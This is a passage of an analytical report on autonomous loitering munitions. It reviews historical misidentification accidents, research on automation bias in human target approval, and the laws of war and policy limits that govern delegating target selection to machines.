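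The two figures are compatible because there were so few missiles to shoot at. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have made up about 0.2% of the engagements. A loitering munition searching a district full of civilian vehicles for one launcher faces the same difficulty.

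The Defense Science Board traced part of the trouble to Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol and to operators who had learned to trust the software. Such a design would be necessary under a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control. It also called for safe return corridors for aircraft and for fixing the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed badly in many training exercises before the war.

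"Largely automatic" does not mean that nobody pressed a button. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, as Hawley explained in an essay for the think tank CNAS (2017), and the British board found that the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. The software supplied the classification and people acted on it. (Whether such an approval is much of a safeguard is a question of its own.)

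Patriot did the job the Army had sent it to do. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of these missiles caused damage or deaths. That record covers only ballistic missiles, so it does not justify such broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles.

### Signals and echoes that fitted

The harbour radar in the earlier example was invented, but something similar seems to have nearly brought down an American bomber in the 1991 Gulf War. According to an article on the military news site The War Zone, B-52s were flying into Iraq very low at night while F-4G aircraft above them looked for air-defence radars. One F-4G crew detected the radar of an anti-aircraft gun in the bombers' path and fired a HARM, a high-speed anti-radiation missile.

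Several types of gun radar had very similar signals, so the emitter library grouped many of them under one default label for anti-aircraft artillery. The signals from the B-52's tail radars apparently fell under the same label. The missile homed on the bomber and exploded just behind it, destroying the tail gun and the missile-warning system. The crew nearly hit the ground before regaining control, but landed safely in Saudi Arabia.

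This case is less certain than the Patriot ones. The War Zone calls the launch the most opaque part of the story, and accounts differ on whether the missile homed on the bomber's tail-gun radar or its missile-warning radar. Some people say the F-4G crew had mistaken the bomber's signal for an Iraqi one. If so, a human made the first mistake, though the coarse label would help explain it.

A radar echo can also mislead a weapon. Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles. Watts explains that in automatic mode it can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. During the same war, Iraq launched two anti-ship missiles toward a group of ships that included the American battleship *Missouri*. The *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that decoys radar. The Phalanx on an escorting American frigate,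 the *Jarrett*, locked on to the chaff and opened fire, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. The naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island reports that one sailor was wounded.

The *Missouri*'s decoy therefore worked on the wrong weapon. The frigate's crew probably had very little time to notice. HMS *Gloucester*, a British ship nearby, fired missiles less than 50 seconds after its radar detected the attack, and one destroyed an Iraqi missile.

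### The right kind of object on the wrong side

A Phalanx gun aboard the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri* shot down an American A-6E Intruder on June 4, 1996, during an exercise about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a practice target containing radar-reflecting material to make it easier to lock on to, but the gun fired at the aircraft instead, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both aviators ejected, and the *Yuugiri* picked them up.

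The day after a Japanese gun shot down a U.S. Navy plane, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996) reported that a Japanese naval official at first suspected a mechanical problem. Investigators later blamed the gunnery officer and the captain (*Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, The Virginian-Pilot, October 1996). This kind of gun is built to shoot at both the aircraft and the object behind it. A radar echo doesn't show that either is off limits, so the people in charge had to protect the aircraft by deciding when and where to let the gun fire. The finding of human error is consistent with the gun having worked as its makers intended.

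A similar confusion occurred on March 24, 2003, the day after the Tornado's loss, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

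In this case the pilot, not the missile, decided to attack, and the missile struck a genuine air-defence radar that belonged to friendly forces. A more accurate seeker would only have hit it more reliably. The case also involved two systems that could each prompt the other to fire. The Patriot's lock-on gave the pilot reason to think that an enemy was about to shoot, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the battery was preparing to fire at the jet.

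### Missiles that lost their first target

On May 25, 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets approached a British carrier group and launched Exocet anti-ship missiles. These missiles fly most of the way on stored directions, then switch on their own radar and home in on a ship. The British ships fired chaff. A defence minister told Parliament that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983).

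The *Atlantic Conveyor* was a container ship that the British government had requisitioned. Both missiles struck its port side near the stern, and fire spread to decks full of fuel and ammunition. Twelve of the 149 people aboard died, nine of them after entering the water. Sailors on the frigate *Brilliant* had tracked the missiles all the way on television monitors, but the frigate's weapons could not reach them, according to diary extracts on the British blog Think Defence.

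When an MP put to the minister the common account that chaff had diverted the missiles from the carrier *Hermes*, the minister replied only that the Argentines had fired at the group. Think Defence writes that the missiles flew through the chaff cloud and on to the next ship they detected, but the minister's answer does not confirm this. Outsiders cannot yet check all the testimony because one file of witness statements to the board of inquiry is closed, according to the catalogue entry for The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict*.

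This was hardly a failure for Argentina, since the ship was carrying helicopters, tents for the whole task force and 600 cluster bombs, and its loss hurt the British. It counts as an error of selection only because no Argentine chose that ship. The warships escaped by firing chaff, and the missiles then homed on the next large echo in the area. They could have homed on a neutral freighter in the same place, because it would have returned an echo too.

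An anti-radiation missile that loses its target may have no other target to home in on. On April 28, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a Yugoslav radar near the Bulgarian border locked on to a NATO jet, whose pilot fired a HARM in self-defence. The radar then shut down, and the missile flew on and destroyed a house with nobody inside in a suburb of Sofia, three miles from the city centre, according to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*.

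Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* speculated that the radar crew had provoked the shot near the border and switched off its radar on purpose. They may have, but crews also switch off to survive. A British minister said in Hansard (1999) that six missiles in all had fallen on Bulgaria by early June and that NATO had admitted five were its own. The Irish Times' *A long litany of NATO mistakes hits a new low* reports that another of the six, also an anti-radar missile, exploded outside a village west of Sofia on May 7. None of the six hurt anyone.

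The seeker lost the only signal it could follow, and the weapon continued unguided on a ballistic path into the house. The seeker had not misidentified the house as a radar. A Harpy should be less prone to this kind of accident because it can resume its search, but searching again exposes it to the kind of error that occurred with the Exocets.

### Which accidents come to light

Six of the eight accidents hit friendly or allied forces. This probably reflects which accidents get investigated, rather than any unusual danger to friendly forces. Governments investigate these cases because the victims are their own people, and the investigators can question the crew that fired. The board that studied the Tornado accident acknowledged that it could not have built so accurate a picture without the US Army's help. Families on the enemy's side will rarely get such an inquiry. If an anti-radiation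 missile destroys a civilian radar deep in hostile territory, the side that fired it may even record the strike as a success.

For this reason the cases are good evidence that each kind of error happens with weapons in service, but almost no evidence of how often. Calculating an error rate from the three HARM accidents would require knowing how many missiles were fired and how many hit the wrong thing unnoticed. Patriot is the exception, because investigators knew roughly how many friendly flights there had been, but two shootdowns are still a small sample. A system that averaged one such accident per campaign could easily have produced two, and so could a system that averaged four. The cases also can't show whether people choosing every target would have done better, because the list leaves out accidents in which people chose the target.

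More recent cases can be hard to classify. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and narrowly missed a second aircraft, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. The outcome resembles that of the Patriot shootdowns, but the error is of the same kind only if the ship's software, and not its crew, first identified the jet as a threat.

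Some of these causes apply to loitering munitions more directly than others. A default label that covers too many radars could mislead a Harpy, as it apparently misled the HARM. The Patriot crew's one-minute deadline is less relevant to a munition that can circle for hours. None of these eight weapons spent hours searching or recognised its target with a camera, so the accidents provide little evidence about errors that build up over a long flight, and none about mistaking an excavator for a tank on camera.

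## Does a person approving each target prevent these errors?

People also choose wrong targets, sometimes by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

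In 2018 an American strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. The military's review noted that the analysts felt pressure to launch quickly and disagreed about who was in the vehicle (Rainforest Journalism Fund, *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia*, 2023). The review found that the analysts had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

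A fair comparison is therefore between the machine and people working amid the fear, haste and poor video of war, rather than an ideally careful observer.

### Could a machine be more careful than a soldier?

A munition is expendable, so it doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and engineers can set it to pass over anything doubtful. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, believed a missile was coming straight at them, so waiting seemed dangerous. A munition also doesn't get tired or want revenge. In an experiment with Israeli military personnel, discussed below, participants who felt more vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

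An Australian experiment suggests that even trained people can often misidentify targets. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 officer cadets to play a gunner protecting colleagues. Each cadet watched 12 short videos and was allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that cadets who saw the clearer footage chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, meaning that most of them shot the person with the camera.

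In a second series, where the stranger carried a gun or a phone, the same calculation gives about 94% correct answers for the phone. Human error rates, like those of detection networks, can vary greatly between scenes.

The best argument for a human check is that a person can use facts nobody listed in advance. The operator in the radar example waited until the truck had left a farmyard where there were people. Someone watching a video may notice a school bus, a hospital sign or a crew with its hands up. Engineers could train software to recognise each of these, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. A human check matters most for errors that a perfect classifier would still make, such as striking a real radar beside a clinic. But a person can make out little when the vehicle is only four pixels long in the image.

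### Why a hit rate doesn't settle it

To find out which is more accurate, researchers would have to show the same scenes to people alone, to the software alone, and to people using the software. They would need to know what each object was and record how often each arrangement accepted true and false targets. The scenes should come from places that were not in the software's training data, and should include objects that belong to the target class but should not be struck. The people should be as tired and hurried as they would be in war. No army or manufacturer seems to have published such a test for a loitering munition.

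Manufacturers publish hit rates instead. Shield AI's president told Aviation Week that munitions assisted by its software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts (Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). This figure may mostly measure how well munitions fly through jamming and steer in their final approach. It doesn't show how often the object struck was what the attackers thought it was.

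In the earlier search example, the hypothetical munition searches 50 square kilometres containing one true target. It strikes something on 96% of its flights but strikes the true target on only 57%. A maker who counted every impact on an object as a hit, including impacts on decoys, could advertise the 96% figure.

A comparison of people and machines has to count errors per false target encountered. Even the share of strikes that hit the right target would not be enough, because it depends on how many false targets there were, as with the Patriot shootdowns.

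### What experiments have found about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on this in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

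People who knew very little about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with middling knowledge and 16% for those with the most. These figures measure how much people relied on the advice, but they don't show how often it misled them, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured errors directly by giving 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the task used in the earlier survey. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated survey respondents aged 25 or under. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets abandoned a correct answer about 8% of the time and the survey respondents about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their rate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs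 from 4% to 12%).

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study's design can't prove it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The task was also easier than real target approval in one important way, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer approving targets usually sees the machine's proposal first.

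*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people tried to tell enemy fighters from civilians and reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them at random. The robot's objections contained no information, so people would have done best to ignore them.

Other recent work found the opposite or no clear effect. Dobos and colleagues added labels imitating the output of recognition software to some of their videos. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' choices. However, the researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and the estimates are imprecise enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

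*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who did this work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. The difference disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

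This is good evidence that soldiers do not simply defer to computers, but weaker evidence that they catch a computer's mistakes. A person can distrust software more than a colleague and still approve too many bad targets from both. More detail made people as willing to approve the system's targets as the officers' targets, which is an improvement only if the system's targets are sound.

The results conflict less than they seem to. The Australian cadets could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, so they had little need for a label. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, when part of the aircraft was completely hidden. People probably defer more when they have less evidence of their own, which is also when a human check is most needed.

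A more accurate machine can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. They concluded that the best approach was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people.

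This policy may suit fact-checking, but it could be dangerous in a weapon. In the earlier camera example, the software gave the excavator a confidence of 0.80 and the tank behind the hedge 0.68. Under this policy, a person might check the tank while the munition attacked the excavator without anyone checking it.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases for a class of people, suspected fighters, and recommend instances by name as targets. Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the first weeks of the campaign, according to a passage of *Black Box Warfare* quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security. A person approved or rejected each target, but many operators reportedly took as little as 20 seconds.

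The 20-second figure is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite later reporting in The Washington Post and say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Even if the figure is right, "as little as" describes the fastest approvals, not the average, and other people may have checked a name before or after that step.

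The two explanations differ on whether the failure lay with operators or with the rules commanders set. If operators rushed, more time might have helped. But if commanders had decided that a fairly uncertain identification was good enough, a careful operator could have spent an hour checking a name and still approved it within the rules.

The reports of 20-second approvals are also hard to reconcile with the aversion that Israeli personnel showed in the experiment. One possible explanation is that participants in an experiment know researchers are watching them and don't have thousands of names waiting for review.

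### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, including over 100 children under 12, according to UN and Iranian figures cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

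The reason the missile hit the school is much less certain. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The officials are unnamed, and the Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, to speed up their work, but the public record doesn't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

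The satellite images make the outdated-intelligence explanation plausible, since an old record could still have listed the school as part of the base. If that is what happened, the missile may have struck exactly where people had directed it, and a manufacturer would count the strike as a hit. A person who checked the proposed target against the same old record would have found no discrepancy, while a recent satellite image would have shown the wall.

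### American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

An early version of Maven, which used AI to detect objects in drone video, reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) compares civilian harm before and after that date for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. Airwars collects local reports of deaths from declared or suspected American strikes and grades their reliability (*US Forces in Somalia*). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

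| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the true risk had not changed, a difference this large between groups of 64 and 153 strikes would still appear about one time in four.

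Shabibi acknowledges that other factors also contributed. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. It loosened rules that had required commanders there to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and it used contractors more. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it.

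The study therefore doesn't show that Maven caused the extra deaths. It is some evidence against the claim that AI assistance visibly reduced civilian harm in Somalia, though it can't rule out that harm would have been even worse without it. Either way, if a system helps people find and approve more than twice as many targets, civilian deaths can rise even when each approval is as careful as before.

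Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed their friend Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but a person misjudged what it was doing there.

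### When approval is a real check

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). How much approval helps depends on how many wrong proposals the person rejects. The table adds a reviewer to the earlier 50-square-kilometre search. The munition needs the reviewer's approval before each attack and keeps searching after a refusal.

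| Reviewer | Hits the true target | Hits a wrong object | Hits a wrong object if no true target is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 39% | 63% |
| Rejects 10% of wrong proposals and no right ones | 59% | 37% | 59% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones | 73% | 11% | 18% |

A good reviewer prevents most wrong attacks, while one who approves nearly everything makes almost no difference. Preventing a wrong attack also helps the attacker, because the munition can still reach the true target. The percentages of rejected proposals are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for any loitering munition.

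To review a target well, an operator most obviously needs time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 200 metres in about seven seconds, the shortest time limit in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. With a cheap camera, the target may not be recognisable until the drone is that close. An operator has a much better chance of judging the target correctly if the munition can circle while they look again, as long as the communications link holds.

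Extra time does little to help a reviewer who has no independent information. A reviewer who sees only the software's label and the picture it was based on is likely to make the same mistakes as the software. A different sensor, a recent photograph or a current map of schools and clinics can reveal an error that isn't visible in the first picture. It probably also helps if reviewers record their own identification before they see the software's.

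The reviewer must also be able to refuse, which depends partly on the munition's default. Jamming removes the human check if the munition attacks unless somebody stops it, but prevents the attack if the munition needs a person's approval. After launch, nobody could approve or stop an attack by the V2U drones that had no modems. Refusal also depends on superiors. The analysts in Somalia felt pressure to get the strike out, and Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could instruct personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. Under such procedures, even an operator with no automation bias would approve bad targets.

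Finally, there must be enough reviewers for the number of proposals. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, the same list would take more than 1,500 shifts. Armies adopt these systems partly to save such labour, but cutting staff also removes people who might have noticed a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, 20 people in an American corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

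Shereshevsky sees a further danger in the volume of targets, even if every one is lawful. He contrasts a human team that finds a hundred targets a year with a system that proposes fifty a day. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. He acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, but it points to a limit of case-by-case approval, because a reviewer who looks at one target at a time has no occasion to ask whether there have already been too many targets.

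## What do the laws of war and proposed new rules allow?

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained in a submission to the UN Secretary-General that these laws already restrict such weapons and prohibit some of them, such as any that are indiscriminate by nature. It added that governments disagree about what further limits follow from the existing rules.

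Much of the disagreement concerns Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that governs wars between states. Russia and Ukraine have joined it, but the United States, Israel and India have not. Customary law, which binds every state, contains many of the same rules, but not all governments outside the Protocol accept its exact wording as custom.

### Does the attack happen at launch or at impact?

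The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This is easy to apply to a rifle shot, which takes a second, but it does not settle whether the attack happens when a munition that searches for two hours takes off or when it dives.

Whether the attack is the launch or each strike matters because Article 57 places the duties of precaution and proportionality on those who plan or decide on an attack. If the attack is the launch, they can verify the target and weigh civilian harm before take-off, using what they know then. If each strike is an attack, somebody needs adequate information about the particular object and its surroundings when the munition selects it.

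One argument for the launch view is that only people can plan or decide anything in the legal sense, and the last person to decide is the one who orders the launch. *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, includes the related principle that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines.

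One argument for the strike view is that, under Article 52, whether an object is a military objective depends partly on "the circumstances ruling at the time". A truck carrying shells may be carrying wounded civilians an hour later. Land mines raised the same problem earlier. The 1987 Red Cross commentary on the Protocol reports a general feeling that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers somebody, which may be months after soldiers laid it.

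The choice between the two views can change the result of a proportionality judgement. Suppose a commander sends ten munitions into a district with ten enemy radars, and each munition will hit a different one. Nine of the radars stand in empty fields, but the tenth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill 20 civilians. If the launch of all ten munitions is one attack, the commander weighs 20 deaths against destroying ten radars. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must weigh the 20 deaths against destroying one radar, which is much harder to defend.

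When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from an attack considered as a whole. This supports counting the radars together, though it leaves open which strikes belong to one attack. Either way, a commander who knew about the clinic would have to take feasible precautions, and excluding the clinic from the search area would usually be feasible.

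Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a munition has no data link, its user cannot see that this has happened or recall the munition. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell is usually in the air for only a minute or two, and little changes in that time. The same article covers the choice of weapon, so an army that also owns munitions with a link would need a good reason, perhaps heavy jamming, to use one without.

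The launch view is probably right about who has the duties, but it loosens them less than it appears to. A commander must still judge at launch what the munition is likely to do at the end of its search, and the basis for that judgement weakens as the search gets longer or wider. Governments have not settled the matter. American diplomats said in September 2026 that the UN group needed more time on how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting.

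### Can a class be a "specific military objective"?

Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at "a specific military objective", attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one, and attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

Critics of target-class autonomy argue that its users have only a category in mind, not a specific objective. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) repeats the ICRC's 2021 point about users' limited knowledge. A person who doesn't know which object the munition will hit cannot verify that object, as Article 57 requires, or weigh the harm to the people around it.

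Defenders reply that "specific" need not mean individually known. Gunners have long fired at the flash of an enemy gun they could not see, and a commander may order a soldier to hit any tank that comes down a road. The tank example supports them only partly, because the soldier looks at the tank before firing. Their better argument is that limiting the munition to a narrow class of targets, a small area and a short time can give the user good reason to believe that every object it might select is a lawful target, so it matters much less which one it strikes.

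This reply depends on what the user knows about the area as well as on the target class. Even with a class as narrow as air-defence radars, the user needs reason to believe either that no harbour radar with similar pulses is transmitting in the area or that the munition would reject one.

The main question is how strong those grounds must be, and the Protocol gives no figure. Article 51 describes indiscriminate attacks as being of a nature to strike military and civilian objects "without distinction". A munition that rejects 99 of every 100 false targets distinguishes between them. But it hit a wrong target on 39% of its searches in the earlier 50-square-kilometre example, and a commander who expected that result in a populated district could hardly claim to be directing the attack at a military objective.

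The argument that loitering munitions are indiscriminate applies much more strongly to particular uses than to the weapon itself. An army can use a Harpy lawfully over a desert, so the weapon is not indiscriminate by nature, but a commander can still use it indiscriminately over a city.

### A desert, an airport and a road

Suppose an army uses a loitering munition to look for one air-defence radar in a desert. Aircraft surveyed the area that morning and found no other transmitters and no settlements. Telling the munition to attack any air-defence radar there is therefore nearly the same as telling it to attack that particular one. It also makes little difference whether legality is judged at launch or at the strike, because the facts are unlikely to change within an hour. The instruction would probably be lawful unless the commander had reason to expect a passing convoy or a second radar.

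An air-traffic radar at a civilian airport is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if it also guides an air force's jets and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A munition cannot determine from the radar's pulses whether these conditions are met. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, Article 52 requires attackers to presume that it is civilian.

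Even if the radar is military, the harm from a strike depends on the time of day. The terminal may be empty at three in the morning and full by seven, and destroying the radar while airliners are landing could endanger everyone on board. Planners could rely on a flight schedule under the launch view, but under the strike view they would need to know what was happening at the airport when the munition dived. A person might lawfully choose to attack this radar after checking the terminal and the air traffic, but an order to attack any matching radar in a box that includes the airport would allow a strike without those checks.

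The case for delegating target selection is weakest for trucks on a public road. Suppose 200 trucks use the road each day and 20 of them carry ammunition. A munition that recognises trucks perfectly and strikes the first one it detects will hit a civilian truck nine times out of ten. An order to use it this way fails the legal test on either view of "attack", because a truck becomes a military objective through its use, which the munition cannot detect.

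The mandate could become lawful if the enemy had closed the road to civilians and reconnaissance confirmed that only military convoys were using it. Its lawfulness would then depend almost entirely on the area and the time, and would end when the road reopened. Narrowing the class to truck-mounted rocket launchers would be safer, since they are military wherever they go.

### Surrendering and wounded soldiers

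Article 41 prohibits attacking a soldier who clearly surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, as long as the soldier commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The rule applies if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances "should" recognise, that the soldier has surrendered or cannot fight.

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I bars attacks on anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as hors de combat, which includes soldiers who are surrendering or incapacitated by wounds. An army that argued no one could have recognised a surrender because nobody was watching would seem to be misreading this rule, since attackers could then avoid it by choosing a sensor that cannot detect surrender. The problem is most serious for munitions that attack people, because there may be only a few seconds to distinguish, on camera, a soldier crawling toward a trench from one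 bleeding to death beside it.

Limiting the class of targets to vehicles and equipment helps, but people are usually in or near them. An empty enemy tank remains a lawful target after its crew has surrendered. A munition aimed at the tank might also kill the crew if they are standing beside it with raised hands. Lawyers disagree about whether attackers must count such deaths in the proportionality judgement, because the Protocol's wording mentions only civilians.

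Medical vehicles raise a simpler recognition problem. Several armies have used the same armoured hull for troop carriers and ambulances, with a red cross painted on the ambulances. A system with a camera could be trained to recognise the cross when it is visible, but a seeker that uses only heat patterns might identify both vehicles as targets.

### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results secret, and no international body checks them. Some states outside the Protocol, including the United States, also review new weapons.

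A review of a weapon with target-class autonomy is likely to be useful if it sets conditions on the weapon's use. Reviewers might approve a radar-hunting munition for sparsely populated areas and prohibit its use near civilian airports. To set these conditions properly, they need the munition's error rates from the places where the army expects to use it.

An army can change how a munition behaves by updating its software, without touching the airframe. Adding "truck" to its list of target classes, for example, could make a mostly lawful weapon mostly unlawful. The GGE on LAWS advised states in its December 2025 draft to review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, but the group could not agree on this by September. France listed reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the final report, and the United States said the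 group needed more time to decide when and how such reviews should happen.

### The American approval procedure

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval in addition to the legal review. Under the 2023 version, three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

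They must confirm, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator, so a munition with no data link can only stop.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not normally need these approvals. Operator-supervised defences that protect a base or ship from sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

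The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The latest confirmed version is from 2023. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, but it is unconfirmed whether the command has started work or will take part in these approvals.

### Limits on the mandate

Most proposals for new rules would restrict what people may put in the mandate. In 2021, the ICRC recommended limits on targets, duration, geographic scope, scale and situations of use, according to the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022). The December 2025 draft lists similar limits. The table shows what each limit could achieve and what the user would give up.

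| Limit | Risk it reduces | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Class: only objects that are military by nature | Strikes on trucks and buildings that civilians also use | The munition cannot attack supply trucks, even full ones |
| Area | Encounters with false targets in places nobody has checked | Mobile targets can drive out of the area |
| Duration | Strikes after a ceasefire or the arrival of refugees | Radar crews can switch off and wait |
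| Number of strikes | Repeated errors before anyone notices | The same effect takes more human decisions |
| No civilians present | Harm to bystanders, even after a correct match | The munition is useless in most towns, where an enemy may shelter |
| Ability to abort | Strikes that become unlawful after launch | The munition needs a link that the enemy can jam or locate |

Limits on search area make moving targets harder to attack. If a radar truck can travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, a circle of 50 square kilometres around its last known position is certain to contain it for only four minutes. An army under such a limit would need very recent information or a target that seldom moves. This is a serious restriction, but it also stops commanders from using a wide search to make up for an old sighting.

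Time limits have a similar drawback. Watching one area for a day takes four munitions if each may search for six hours, and twelve if each may search for two. But with the shorter limit, a commander has to decide twelve times whether the mission is still justified, and can use newer information each time.

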